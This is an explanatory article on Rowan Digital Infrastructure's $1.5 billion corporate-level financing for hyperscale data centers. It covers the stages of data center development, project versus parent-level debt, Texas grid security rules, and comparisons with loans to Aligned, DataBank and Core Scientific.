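# Rowan Digital Infrastructure's $1.5 billion financing for hyperscale data centers

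## How a data center developer builds a campus and pays for it

Rowan Digital Infrastructure is a Denver company that builds data center campuses and leases them to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta that run cloud and AI services from very large data centers. In November 2026 it announced $1.5 billion of corporate-level financing, which the company itself raises and can use across several projects (*Rowan Digital Infrastructure Secures $1.5 Billion in Financing for Hyperscale Development Platform*, POWER Magazine, 2026). Most of its earlier borrowing was for a single campus or a single phase of one. A developer's reasons for wanting both kinds of financing depend on what it does in the years before a tenant moves in and whose money it spends during that time.

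### Rowan and its capacity figures

Quinbrook Infrastructure Partners, an investment manager that specializes in energy infrastructure, founded Rowan in November 2020 as a joint venture with Birch Infrastructure. Rowan originally offered data center operators land with cheap renewable power. By January 2023, when Quinbrook (2023) announced new managers and a San Francisco headquarters, Quinbrook owned all of Rowan. Quinbrook's press releases consistently give 2020 as the founding year, but its undated portfolio page, *Rowan Digital Infrastructure*, gives 2022, possibly because Quinbrook took full ownership around then.

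Charley Daitch, who had led energy and water teams at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, joined Rowan as chief commercial officer in October 2023. He became chief executive in November 2024, when the company had just over 70 staff (Rowan, 2024). According to Quinbrook's *Leading hyperscale data centre developer at the heart of the AI boom*, Rowan has since grown to more than 175 staff, and its founders bet that access to large amounts of power would decide where hyperscalers could build.

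The industry measures a data center's size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), each equal to 1,000 MW. Rowan's home page, last modified on 27 May 2026, lists four very different quantities: 230 MW operational, 1.2 GW leased, 1.6 GW of contracted power and a pipeline of 6 GW.

Operational capacity is finished and in use by a tenant. Rowan's 230 MW corresponds to a single project, the first phase of its Bauxite campus in Maryland. (In January 2023 Quinbrook described a 220 MW first stage at Temple, Texas, as nearly complete. The 230 MW figure is too small to include both, so Rowan may have sold the Temple stage, or may count it as land with power rather than as a data center.) Leased capacity has a signed tenant but may not be built yet. If the 1.2 GW includes the operational part, Rowan still has to deliver about 970 MW to its tenants. Contracted power most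 naturally means the power that utilities have agreed to supply. On that reading, about 400 MW of it has no tenant.

The pipeline figure is the least firm. Quinbrook describes the same 6 GW as "under evaluation" in one place and "under active development" in another, and a site under evaluation may never be built. The pipeline also grows much faster than buildings do. Rowan put it above 2.5 GW in March 2025 and above 5 GW that September. Other developers are also proposing more than is likely to be built. In May 2026, projects asking to connect to the Texas grid totaled 439 GW, five times the grid's record demand, and about 89 percent of them were data centers. Energy experts told The Texas Tribune (2026) that not all of the projects were likely to go ahead.

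The journalist David Roberts, who interviewed Daitch for the Volts podcast, put Rowan's capacity under construction at roughly 2 GW in November (Roberts, 2026, *Can a developer turn data centers’ reputation around?*). That is more than Rowan had leased in May, so either it has signed more tenants since then or the 2 GW includes later phases of campuses where work has only begun.

### Why hyperscalers rent

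A company as rich as Amazon often buys its own land, but it rents from a developer mainly to save time. Finding a site, securing electricity for it and persuading a county commission can take longer than the construction, so a hyperscaler that needs capacity soon would rather sign for a site where another company has already done this work. Roberts notes that the developer is also the one who most often faces local fights over noise, water, power bills and tax breaks. The tenant often still controls the backup generators and how the site draws power.

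Leasing can also help a hyperscaler raise capital. In November 2026 AWS agreed to sell 75 percent of 13 new data center buildings to a listed Blackstone trust, in a deal worth about $5 billion, and to rent all 13 back. *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres* (Dina, 2026) gives the terms. The lease runs for 12 years, or up to 32 with extensions, and is "triple net", meaning AWS also pays the property taxes, insurance and upkeep. The first year's net income is 7 percent of the price, or about $350 million on $5 billion. *AWS sells majority stake in data centers to Blackstone for $5 billion* (Rojas, 2026) presents the sale as a sign that hyperscalers are turning to outside capital to pay for AI infrastructure. Amazon can normally borrow at less than 7 percent, so it presumably gets something besides cash from the deal, such as the freedom to leave after 12 years.

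AWS built those buildings itself, so it bore the risk of not getting a permit or a power line. When a hyperscaler leases from Rowan, Rowan bears that risk.

The 13 buildings are powered shells. They have walls, a roof and a power supply, and the tenant installs the electrical and cooling equipment. A turnkey data center comes with that equipment and needs only the tenant's computers. Rowan offers both, but turnkey buildings cost it much more. In May 2026 it borrowed nearly $3 billion to build 300 MW of turnkey capacity at Temple (Rowan, 2026). Three months earlier it had borrowed about $550 million for 300 MW at Cinco, its campus near San Antonio. The difference would make sense if the tenant at Cinco will buy most of the equipment.

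### From a piece of land to a refinanced building

The stages below overlap, and a tenant may sign early or late. Each stage generally costs more than the one before, but the project becomes less likely to fail as it advances, so owners pay for the beginning and lenders pay for most of the end.

**Site control.** The developer buys land or pays the landowner for an option, which is the right to buy it later at an agreed price. It uses its own money because a bank has nothing to lend against yet. If the project stops here, the developer loses the option fee and the cost of surveys. It can resell any land it bought outright, though perhaps for less than it paid. The holdings can be large. Rowan controls more than 1,350 acres around Temple.

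**Grid application and deposits.** Next the developer applies to the utility for interconnection, the approval and construction of a link between the site and the grid. Engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the load and what the utility would have to add. The developer pays for the studies and then must guarantee the cost of the new equipment with cash or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the utility if the developer does not. In an August 2026 letter to the governor of Texas, Rowan (2026) wrote that it provides financial backing for any transmission or distribution upgrades its projects require, but it gave no sums. It also supported rules that tie firm financial commitments to each stage of development.

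A developer that withdraws at this point cannot recover its study fees and may also forfeit part of its deposit, depending on the utility's terms and how much work the utility has done. The project can also stop for reasons unrelated to the site. In August 2026, when connection requests had reached 474 GW, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection in Texas. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), projects that do not meet the requirements will be refused a connection. Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a law firm's note to developers, describes the order as an immediate pause on approvals.

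**Permits.** While the grid studies run, the developer seeks zoning and building permits, a water supply, and usually an air permit for diesel backup generators. It pays for lawyers and engineers and, increasingly, for things the town wants. In September 2026 Rowan promised $38 million for water infrastructure and a community center in Temple. If an application fails, most of the money spent on it is lost, because the work can't be used elsewhere. A refusal also lowers the land's value, because other data center developers know that a project was turned down there.

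**Equipment orders.** Transformers, switchgear and generators can take years to arrive, so a developer that waits for its construction loan before ordering them will deliver late. Developers therefore pay manufacturers' deposits early, again from their own funds. If a project falls through, the developer loses the deposits or pays to cancel unless it can use the equipment at another site, which gives a company with several campuses an advantage over a company with one. A developer building a powered shell risks less because the tenant buys much of the equipment.

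**The lease.** Signing a tenant costs the developer little, but it changes the project more than any other step. Until then the developer has a site with power and permits but no income in view. Once a hyperscaler signs a long lease, banks will lend against the future rent. Some investors refuse to build without a lease. Blackstone often signs leases of at least 15 years with investment-grade hyperscalers before construction starts, according to an unnamed person familiar with its thinking cited in *Blackstone Extends the Data Center Buying Spree* (Pau and Gardizy, 2026), a newsletter of the news site The Information. If no tenant comes, everything the developer has spent so far is tied up in the site, and it can look for another customer or sell. After a tenant signs, delays become a new risk, because such leases commonly let the tenant claim compensation for late delivery, or walk away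 if the delay is long enough.

**The construction loan.** At this stage, lenders begin to pay for most of the work. They usually release the money in installments as the building goes up, and they expect the owners to have put in their share first. According to Quinbrook's timeline, Rowan broke ground one to six months before it closed each of its loans for Bauxite's three phases and for Cinco, so other money paid for the first months of work. Stopping halfway through construction is the most expensive way for a project to fail, because a half-finished data center is worth much less than it cost to build. The owners' share absorbs the loss before the lenders lose anything.

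The tenant starts paying rent when the developer hands over the building. Bauxite's first phase broke ground in August 2024, was substantially complete 11 months later, in July 2025, and was fully delivered late that year. Delivery ends the construction risk, but the tenant could still stop paying, or it could leave at the end of its term and the developer could fail to find a replacement of the same quality.

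**Long-term refinancing.** A construction loan lasts a few years. The developer repays it by selling or by taking out a longer loan against rent that is already coming in. Virginia had an example of each in June 2026. In *Blue Owl Capital Provides $975M for Northern Virginia Data Center*, Pascus (2026) reported a $975 million recapitalization of a fully leased project. In *Blackstone scores $3.5B in sale of NoVa data center stakes*, Walter-Warner (2026) reported that the property company Digital Realty had agreed to buy Blackstone's majority stake in three fully leased data centers, at a price that valued the three at $7.8 billion. Deals like these return the owners' money, with a profit if all has gone well, and the owners can spend it on the next site. If the market is bad when the construction loan falls due, they must negotiate an extension, put in more of their own money or sell at a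 low price.

### Debt, equity and the company that borrows

The owners' money is equity. An equity investor buys a share of the company or project, has no right to repayment, and receives whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. A lender has a right only to interest and to repayment by a set date.

A hypothetical campus costs $1 billion, of which the owners supply $250 million and lenders $750 million. Leaving interest aside, if the campus sells for $1.2 billion, the lenders get their $750 million back and the owners get $450 million, 80 percent more than they put in. If it sells for $900 million, the lenders are still repaid in full, but the owners recover only $150 million. At $700 million, the owners get nothing and the lenders lose $50 million. Borrowing therefore makes the owners' percentage gains and losses much larger than the percentage change in the value of the campus.

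Rowan's construction loans go to project companies, separate legal entities that each own one campus or phase. The borrower at Cinco is Rowan Cinco LLC. Its financing consists of a $536 million term loan and a letter of credit facility of up to $15 million, according to *Rowan $551 million project financing of Medina County, Texas, data center*, a note by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks. A term loan is a fixed amount that the borrower repays by a set date and cannot draw again. Bauxite's third phase has its own borrower, Rowan Frederick III, LLC, according to Davis Polk's *Rowan $925 million project financing of three data centers*. Because these companies are separate, lenders to one project have a claim on its building and lease that creditors of Rowan's other projects do not. If the project fails, its lenders generally cannot seek repayment from the rest of Rowan, except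 under any guarantees that the parent has given.

Corporate-level financing goes to the developer or its holding company. It often includes a revolving credit facility, which the borrower can draw, repay and draw again up to a limit. DataBank, another US data center company, closed corporate and project financing together: an $800 million revolving facility for general corporate purposes and a $650 million increase in the construction loan for a Texas campus (Telecompaper, *DataBank secures USD 1.45 bln to support data centre expansion*). Corporate financing can pay the deposit on a site that has no lease yet, which a construction loan cannot. In *Rechenzentrumsentwickler Rowan erhält 1,5 Mrd. Dollar Kredite*, Seyfferth (2026) explains Rowan's new loans by its need for cash before it breaks ground.

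Lenders to a parent company get paid from a project only after the project's own lenders, which is called structural subordination. Suppose the owner of the invented campus had borrowed $100 million of its $250 million at the corporate level. If the campus sells for $800 million, the project's lenders are repaid their $750 million in full, and only $50 million reaches the parent, half of what it owes its corporate lender. In return for this weaker position, corporate lenders can be repaid from several projects, so a surplus from one may make up for a failure at another.

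### Blackstone buys into Rowan

Rowan has raised outside equity before. In August 2024 the University Pension Plan Ontario, a Canadian pension fund, invested alongside Quinbrook on undisclosed terms (Quinbrook, *UPP invests in data center developer Rowan Digital Infrastructure*, 2024). The large transaction came in April 2026, and the buyer was Blackstone, the world's largest alternative asset manager.

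On 9 April, Quinbrook and Blackstone announced that funds affiliated with Blackstone had acquired a "significant minority stake" in Rowan, but they gave no percentage or price. The announcement appeared in Quinbrook's *Rowan Digital Infrastructure Announces Strategic Recapitalization* (2026). Blackstone's lawyers used the same phrase in Simpson Thacher's *Blackstone Acquires Significant Minority Stake in Rowan Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

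The 49 percent figure comes from press reports. Pau and Gardizy published it on 2 April, a week before the announcement, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the deal. They also reported that Rowan would likely be valued at about $3.8 billion, excluding debt. IREI's *Blackstone acquires 49% stake in Rowan Digital Infrastructure* (2026), a trade notice of 7 April, gives the same two numbers. A week later, w.media's *Blackstone acquires 49 percent stake in Rowan Digital Infrastructure* (2026) also gives the percentage, citing only a press release, but the companies' release doesn't include one.

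The two versions can both be true, since 49 percent is a significant minority. The figure is probably right but remains unconfirmed. Both trade notices came after The Information's report and offer no other evidence for the number, so all three may rest on the same few people. At a value of $3.8 billion, a 49 percent stake would have cost Blackstone about $1.9 billion.

Who controls Rowan is just as unclear. One of Pau and Gardizy's sources expected Blackstone to get strong control rights, whereas IREI reports that Quinbrook is keeping operational control. Both could be true, because an investor with just under half the shares can hold vetoes over budgets, borrowing and sales while its partner runs the company day to day.

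In late March, The Information reported that Rowan would probably be worth more than $10 billion including debt. Its valuation without debt was $3.8 billion, which implies debt of more than $6 billion, but by Quinbrook's count Rowan had raised a little more than $4 billion. The Temple loan of nearly $3 billion, which closed in May, would explain the difference if the $10 billion estimate already included it.

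The most important unknown for Rowan's later borrowing is where Blackstone's money went. Money spent on new shares goes to the company, while money spent on existing shares goes to their previous owner. Quinbrook and Blackstone wrote that the deal strengthened Rowan's capacity to finance its pipeline, which suggests that Rowan received at least some new cash. But Pau and Gardizy describe earlier talks for Quinbrook to sell a stake to another investment firm, Sixth Street, which suggests that Blackstone paid Quinbrook. If most of the money went to Quinbrook, Rowan ended April with a rich new shareholder but not much more to spend on land, deposits and equipment, which would help explain why it borrowed again seven months later.

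## Rowan's $1.5 billion of corporate-level financing, November 2026

Rowan announced $1.5 billion in financing around 12 November 2026, the day POWER Magazine published the press release. The release uses the plural "corporate-level financings", so there was more than one transaction. Seyfferth describes the whole sum as loans. Rowan therefore took on debt this time, whereas in April Blackstone bought a minority stake.

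Rowan's list of announcements, *News & Perspectives*, shows only one earlier corporate-level loan up to August 2026, for $300 million. The new financings are five times as large and about half the size of the construction loan for Temple. White & Case, the law firm that advised the lead bank, put the Temple loan at $2.9 billion and called it the largest financing in Rowan's history.

### The $300 million facility of 2025

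Rowan closed its first corporate-level loan in September 2025. Rowan (2025) announced it together with a $925 million construction loan for the third phase of Bauxite, with a headline figure of $1.2 billion. That figure is not comparable with November's $1.5 billion, because three quarters of the $1.2 billion was for a single campus.

The $300 million facility consisted of a term loan and a letter of credit facility, and Rowan planned to invest the money in early-stage development projects. Apterra, which finances infrastructure developers, provided the facility and was its sole bookrunner, collecting investors' orders and dividing the loan among them. Investec, Standard Chartered and Celtic Bank joined Apterra in arranging the loan. Rowan's release does not give the interest rate, the repayment date, any security the lenders hold or the split between the term loan and the letter of credit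 facility.

The Bauxite loan in the same release came from a different group, led by the large commercial banks SMBC, MUFG, Mizuho and Societe Generale. Institutional investors, a category that usually includes insurers and credit funds, took up the corporate facility and offered more than Rowan wanted to borrow. Rowan presented this demand as broad support for its growth plans, but investors also consider a loan's interest rate, and a high enough rate will attract them to quite risky projects.

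Kevin Mammel, Rowan's chief financial officer, called the facility the "first of its kind". It was the first for Rowan, but the release includes no comparison with other companies' loans, so the phrase is weak evidence that the facility was new to the industry. Mammel also cited the deal as proof of a strong balance sheet, and in February 2026 Rowan said the facility strengthened that balance sheet. A loan adds equal amounts of cash and debt, so it did not make Rowan richer, but it let Rowan commit money to new sites without asking its shareholders each time.

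The November announcement describes the new financings as adding money, which suggests that they come on top of the 2025 facility. If so, Rowan could have up to $1.8 billion of corporate credit. But companies that raise a much larger loan often use part of it to repay an older one, because the older lenders may have security or veto rights that the new lenders want. If Rowan did that, the net increase in its corporate credit would be at least $1.2 billion.

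### A campus before its construction loan

A hypothetical 300 MW turnkey campus shows how such money is spent. The campus costs $3.4 billion to develop and build, including interest, and is worth $3.6 billion once it is complete and has a tenant. Construction lenders will provide $3 billion, close to the size of the real loan at Temple. The utility security is based on a rate from a draft Texas rule, and the other sums and dates are invented.

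| Month | What the developer does | Corporate cash in use | Letter of credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buys land for $60 million | $60 million | None |
| 3 | Applies for a grid connection and gives the utility security | $60 million | $15 million |
| 9 | Pays $40 million for engineering, permits and utility fees, and $50 million for a substation and lines | $150 million | $15 million |
| 12 | Pays $150 million in deposits to equipment manufacturers | $300 million | $15 million |
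| 18 | Signs a tenant and closes the construction loan | Depends on who supplies the equity | Replaced by the project's own letter of credit |

By month 18 the developer is using $315 million of corporate credit and has not begun the main construction work. Rowan's entire 2025 facility would have fallen slightly short of covering this campus, while the new $1.5 billion could cover four such campuses at once.

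At an illustrative rate of 8 percent, interest on the cash comes to about $19 million over the 18 months. The developer spends half of the cash in month 12, so it pays interest on that half for only six months. Ordering the equipment at the start would add $12 million in interest.

The letter of credit is cheaper than a cash loan because the bank pays out only if the utility demands payment. If the bank charges 2 percent a year, the $15 million guarantee costs $300,000 annually, compared with $1.2 million to borrow the same sum at 8 percent. The developer must repay anything the bank pays the utility, so the guarantee counts against the developer's credit limit from the day the bank issues it.

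### Utility security in Texas

The $15 million comes from a March 2026 proposal by the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator. According to *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a developer would have to give security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $15 million for 300 MW, before the utility would study its connection. The draft also included a non-refundable fee of another $50,000 per megawatt, charges for the study, and advance payment of all direct connection costs.

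Rowan's 300 MW Cinco campus has a letter of credit facility of up to $15 million, the same amount as the draft security. This may be a coincidence, since developers also use letters of credit to guarantee other payments.

The security is meant to discourage speculative requests. Texas had more than 438 GW of requests in June 2026, and at $50,000 per megawatt, developers would have had to post about $22 billion. Rowan's 6 GW pipeline would require $300 million if every site were in Texas, the same amount as its 2025 facility.

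The amount of money needed to prove that a developer is serious was disputed. Schaper Energy Consulting, whose clients were planning more than nine gigawatts of large projects in Texas, proposed interim security of only $3,000 per megawatt, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. That would be $900,000 for a 300 MW campus. A developer could afford to put up that much at many sites and abandon most of them, whereas $15 million at each site would force a company of Rowan's size to choose among them. The lower amount would make it easier for small developers to compete but leave a larger number of doubtful projects in the queue.

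The March figures may be higher than what developers now pay. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers* that in June the commission approved rules for the first group of projects and reduced the non-refundable fees.

Under the draft, a developer that withdrew would lose most of its security. According to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, the utility would first deduct its own costs from the security, then keep 80 percent of the rest. If the utility had spent $3 million on the 300 MW campus, $12 million would remain. The developer would get back $2.4 million and lose the other $12.6 million. The utility would subtract the forfeited money from the investment on which it bases its charges, so other customers would pay slightly less.

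A developer that completes its campus would also wait years for a full refund. According to Mondaq's description of the draft, the full refund comes only after the customer has used its contracted peak power for five years. If a campus takes 18 months to prepare and two years to build, the developer would need the guarantee for more than eight years, or longer if the tenant installs its computers gradually.

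### When the money comes back

The campus costs $3.4 billion and the loan is $3 billion, so the owners must put in $400 million first. The developer has already spent $300 million of corporate cash, which counts toward the $400 million.

If nobody else contributes, the developer gets nothing back when the construction loan closes. It must find another $100 million, and the corporate money stays in the campus for about two more years, until a sale or a long-term refinancing.

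The developer gets its $300 million back at closing only if its shareholders, or a new investor in the project, pay the $400 million instead. The project company then uses $300 million of that to reimburse the developer for the land, permits and deposits, and spends the remaining $100 million on construction. The developer can put the $300 million into its next site.

If Rowan recovers its money every 18 months, it could use the $1.5 billion to take four campuses like this one to construction, then another four, within three years. If it has to provide the full $400 million for each campus itself, the same money covers three campuses and is tied up for about three and a half years. Rowan's growth therefore depends on Quinbrook and Blackstone's willingness to keep investing as well as on its lenders. Quinbrook wrote in April that Blackstone's investment would support expansion at existing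 and new sites, but did not mention a commitment to any particular campus.

With a revolving credit facility, the developer can repay the $300 million at closing and stop paying interest on it until it borrows the money again for another site. The cash part of Rowan's 2025 facility was a term loan, so to reuse that money Rowan would have to keep what it gets back from one project and spend it on another. It would pay interest in the meantime, even if it had no site ready.

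When the utility returns a letter of credit, the bank can normally issue another within the same limit. But the Texas draft would let the utility hold the security for years after construction, so the developer needs the project company to provide a replacement when the construction loan closes. The facility at Cinco could provide it, since that facility belongs to the project company and, according to Davis Polk, is revolving. Without a replacement, each completed campus would use another $15 million of the developer's credit for years.

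### What the parent's lenders can lose

Suppose the shareholders did not replace the corporate money. The campus is funded by a $3 billion construction loan, $300 million that the parent borrowed from its own lenders and $100 million from the owners. It is worth $3.6 billion when finished, but its value then falls to $3.2 billion, perhaps because the tenant leaves and the next one will pay only a lower rent. The construction lenders are repaid their $3 billion in full. That leaves only $200 million for the parent, which owes its own lenders $300 million.

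The table shows the result at other sale prices, leaving out interest and selling costs and assuming that the parent has no other assets.

| Sale price of the campus | Construction lenders receive | Parent's lenders receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.6 billion | $3 billion | $300 million | $300 million |
| $3.3 billion | $3 billion | $300 million | Nothing |
| $3.2 billion | $3 billion | $200 million | Nothing |
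| $3.0 billion | $3 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

If the value of the campus falls 11 percent, from $3.6 billion to $3.2 billion, the parent's lenders lose a third of their money. They lose all of it if the value falls 17 percent, while the construction lenders still lose nothing.

Structural subordination causes this difference. The parent owns only shares in the project company, which owns the building and owes the $3 billion. The loans at Cinco and Temple are senior and secured, so if the borrower defaults, the lenders can seize and sell the project's assets and are paid before its other creditors.

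The parent's lenders are in a better position before the construction loan closes. Until then, no other lender has a prior claim on the site, and the parent's lenders may be able to take a mortgage on the land, though the land and permits are worth much less than a finished campus. When construction begins, the site becomes more valuable, but $3 billion of new debt ranks ahead of theirs. They therefore have good reason to ask at that point for repayment or for a share of the money that comes back to the parent.

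They can also lose access to cash without any sale. Construction loan agreements commonly bar the project company from paying its owner while the project is late or over budget. The parent must then find other cash to pay interest on its corporate debt. If it has guaranteed the construction lenders against cost overruns, the delay may also force it to put more money into the project.

Lending to a parent with several campuses reduces the danger mainly when only one of them loses value. Consider a parent with three of these campuses, each worth $3.6 billion with a $3 billion construction loan, and $900 million of corporate debt. If one campus loses $1.2 billion in value and the others lose nothing, the parent gets nothing from the failed campus but still has $1.2 billion of equity in the other two. The corporate lenders receive their full $900 million, while the construction lenders at the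 failed campus lose $600 million.

If each of the three campuses loses $400 million instead, the total fall in value is again $1.2 billion. Every construction lender gets its money back, but the parent receives only $600 million and its lenders lose $300 million. Corporate lenders have less protection against a general fall in demand for data centers, which could affect all three campuses, than against a problem at a single site, such as a county refusing a permit.

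Lenders can ask for security at the parent level. *Vantage's $2 Billion Is Not Backed by Data Centers. Not Yet* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Vantage Data Centers, another developer, has a $2 billion revolving facility initially secured on three sites under development. Such security puts a lender ahead of the parent's unsecured creditors, but not ahead of construction lenders unless they agree.

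Rowan's lenders have some margin for loss. The reported April valuation of $3.8 billion, which excludes debt, is about two and a half times the new loans. But that valuation must include the prospects of sites without tenants yet, and those sites would probably lose value fastest if hyperscalers stopped signing leases.

### Spending before a tenant signs

A developer takes these risks to deliver sooner. At the 7 percent return in AWS's sale to the Blackstone trust, the hypothetical campus would earn $252 million a year, or $21 million a month. One month's earnings would therefore exceed the $19 million of interest on all the money spent before construction. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of early spending, because a developer that delivers sooner must also start borrowing for construction sooner, and under a lease of fixed length it receives the same total rent, only earlier.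 Speed matters more for winning the lease, since a hyperscaler in a hurry may refuse to sign with a slower developer.

The Texas rules are another reason to move quickly. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, now studies projects of 75 MW or more in groups. Webb reported that projects in the first group, called Batch Zero, will get power from the grid's existing capacity, while later ones may wait years for new transmission lines. An ERCOT vice president told the commission that a project must already have completed certain steps to qualify, according to Utility Dive. A developer that had money for those steps early could get ahead of one that was waiting for a tenant.

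Early payment has a further benefit under Senate Bill 6, the Texas law behind the draft rule. Once a utility has approved a customer's request and received the required payment, it must preserve the customer's contracted capacity unless it later refunds the payment. The developer can then offer a tenant a site with a protected claim to power, which is worth much more than a site with a pending application.

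Rowan's financing came too late for Batch Zero, whose applicants were due to learn in August whether they were in it. Applications for the next group should open in summer 2027, and Rowan can use corporate loans to prepare sites before then.

Rowan appears to have already secured power for which it has no tenant. Its home page also lists Percheron, a 275-acre, 300 MW campus in Oregon, among its active projects. Percheron is the only one of the four campuses listed there for which Rowan had not announced a construction loan by August 2026. A corporate loan could pay the early costs of a site like that.

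The cost of failure is large. Suppose that the hypothetical developer still has no tenant in month 18 and gives up:

- It resells the land for $45 million, losing $15 million.
- It loses the $40 million it spent on engineering, permits and fees, and the $50 million for the substation and lines.
- It recovers half of its equipment deposits, losing $75 million.
- It loses $12.6 million of its utility security.

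With interest, the total is about $211 million. A successful campus earns a $200 million profit, so to break even the developer must find tenants for slightly more than half of the campuses it takes this far.

The developer has the most control over the equipment part of this loss. If it can use all the transformers and generators at another campus, the loss falls to about $136 million, and it breaks even if about 40 percent of its campuses find tenants. Standard designs make such transfers easier, but a tenant may insist on its own specifications. The developer can also avoid the $75 million loss by waiting for the lease before ordering, but the equipment and the first rent may then arrive six months later.

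A developer may also be unable to proceed even with a willing tenant. If it has borrowed $300 million for a campus at 8 percent, each month of delay costs $2 million in interest. A six-month hold on grid approvals, which could happen if the one Texas began in August runs long, would cost $12 million per campus, or $48 million for a developer with four campuses at this stage.

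## Corporate-level loans to Aligned, DataBank and Core Scientific

Three other US data center companies raised money in 2026 for purposes like Rowan's, and they disclosed more about their terms than Rowan did about its 2025 facility. Aligned Data Centers borrowed against a pool of six projects, and DataBank borrowed against its whole business. Core Scientific took a loan lasting just under a year while it waits to sell bonds. Rowan's terms may be quite different.

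| | Aligned | DataBank | Core Scientific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 26 March 2026 (announced) | 15 June 2026 (announced) | 23 November 2026 (agreement) |
| Size | $2.58 billion, revolving | $800 million, revolving, with an option to add $200 million | $1.125 billion, of which $925 million is drawn |
| Lenders | Insurers, pension funds and other institutions | Banks led by Citizens Bank | Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and TD Securities arranged it |
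| Repayment | After three years, or up to five with extensions | 2031 | After 364 days |
| Security | Six projects | Not announced | Collateral from two subsidiaries, plus the parent's guarantee |
| Main use | Building the projects in the pool | General corporate purposes | Building AI data centers |
| Interest | Not announced | Not announced | Benchmark rate plus 3.5 points, rising to 4.75 |

### Aligned's pool of projects

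The six projects behind Aligned's loan are in Dallas, Phoenix and Northern Virginia, according to Commercial Property Executive's *Aligned Taps $2.6B Credit Facility for Data Center Expansion*. If Aligned borrows the full amount, the debt will average $430 million per project. PGIM, an investment manager owned by an insurer, confirmed that it was an anchor lender, but the other lenders remain unnamed.

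Meghan Baivier, Aligned's chief financial officer, told Commercial Property Executive that the company can add properties to the pool and remove them over time. Aligned has not published the rules for this. Such loans usually have a borrowing base, which means the lenders give each project an approved value and the borrower may owe no more than a set share of the total. To enter the pool, a project has to meet conditions the lenders set in advance, such as a signed lease, a power agreement and a minimum amount of the owner's money already spent.

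Suppose a pool holds six projects with an approved value of $600 million each. The developer may borrow 70 percent of the total, or $2.52 billion, and has borrowed $2.4 billion. When it finishes one building, it takes out a $500 million long-term loan on that building and removes it from the pool. It can borrow only $2.1 billion against the other five projects, so it uses $300 million of the new loan to repay the pool's lenders, who give up their claim on the building. The developer keeps the other $200 million. If it then adds a new $600 million project, the limit returns to $2.52 billion and it can borrow another $420 million.

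The limit can also fall against the developer's wishes. If a tenant cancels and its project no longer qualifies, the developer has to repay $300 million or find a replacement project, even if the other five are doing well. A developer that pools its projects loses the protection of separate construction loans, but it negotiates one loan instead of six and can move money between sites.

The lenders have a direct claim on the projects, so they avoid structural subordination. They also take little early-stage risk. Baivier described the projects as "more advanced in both leasing and capital expenditure" and said this suited this type of lender. An undeveloped site that had only applied for a grid connection would probably not qualify.

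The loan can still help with such a site indirectly, because borrowing against a leased project frees shareholders' money for land and deposits elsewhere. Aligned had plenty of equity, having raised more than $5 billion in early 2025. Rowan's 2025 facility directly funded early-stage development, which Aligned seems to have left its owners to fund.

### Why the insurers' regulators matter

Banks usually provide revolving loans because they can easily supply the cash when a borrower suddenly draws on one. Insurers generally prefer to lend a fixed sum for a long time. To attract insurers, Aligned had to offer a loan that their regulators would treat as fairly safe.

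State regulators oversee US insurers and work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). According to the NAIC manual, its valuation office gives its opinion of an investment's credit risk as a designation. The main categories run from 1, the safest, to 6. An insurer must hold more capital against a riskier investment, so a poor designation makes the same loan less profitable.

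Capital charges vary widely even within the top category. Mayer Brown, a law firm, gave the basic charges for life insurers under the 2021 rules as 0.158 percent for the safest investments in category 1 and 1.016 percent for the riskiest. On a $100 million share of a loan, that would be $158,000 or $1,016,000. Charges are higher still below investment grade. An insurer would want a higher interest rate to make up for a higher charge, or it might not lend at all. Pension funds do not face these charges, so the designation matters less to them.

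Aligned Data Centers (2026) wrote that it had customized the loan "to achieve capital treatment for insurance companies consistent with investment grade". Milbank (2026), the lenders' law firm, wrote that the aim was to get an investment-grade decision from the NAIC. Neither wrote that the NAIC had made that decision.

Since 1 January 2026, the NAIC has been able to override a private agency's rating if it differs from the NAIC's own analysis by more than three notches, or steps on the rating scale, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*. If the NAIC lowered the rating here, the insurers would need more capital for a loan they had already made. Aligned plans to enlarge the facility and would then probably have to pay more for the additional borrowing.

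### DataBank's general credit

DataBank runs more than 70 data centers in over 25 markets, so its lenders can rely on rent from many existing buildings. Rowan had only one completed project in May. This difference makes it much easier for DataBank to borrow without tying the money to particular sites.

DataBank can spend the $800 million on day-to-day needs, construction and acquisitions (DataBank, 2026). Eight banks, including Citibank, MUFG and Wells Fargo, arranged the loan. DataBank can use up to $200 million of the limit for letters of credit, which would leave $600 million to borrow in cash, according to Davis Polk's *DataBank $800 million corporate revolving credit facility*. Borrowing through a "swing line", which provides small sums at very short notice, is capped at $10 million. The option to add $200 million would raise the total to $1 billion.

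Neither DataBank nor its lawyers announced whether the revolver is secured. The phrase "general corporate purposes" doesn't indicate this either, because it describes how DataBank can use the money, and a corporate revolver can be secured or unsecured.

The $650 million that DataBank raised at the same time is only for its campus at Red Oak, near Dallas. It funds a fourth building of 60 MW and adds to a $2 billion construction loan for the first three, which total 180 MW. The borrowers on the earlier loan were special purpose vehicles (project companies), according to Davis Polk's *DataBank $2 billion project financing of three data centers*. DataBank has said that tenants have leased all three buildings, according to The Real Deal's *DataBank lands more than $1B boost for Red Oak data center megacampus* (2026).

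Banks supplied $400 million of the Red Oak increase. DataBank raised the other $250 million through its first private sale of notes to institutional investors. The banks thus lent against DataBank's general credit, while the institutions financed a building on a campus with tenants. Aligned's insurers also chose well-advanced projects.

Rowan's 2025 facility is an exception because institutional investors funded its early-stage sites. Those investors may have been credit funds, which aren't subject to insurers' capital rules and often accept more risk for a higher return.

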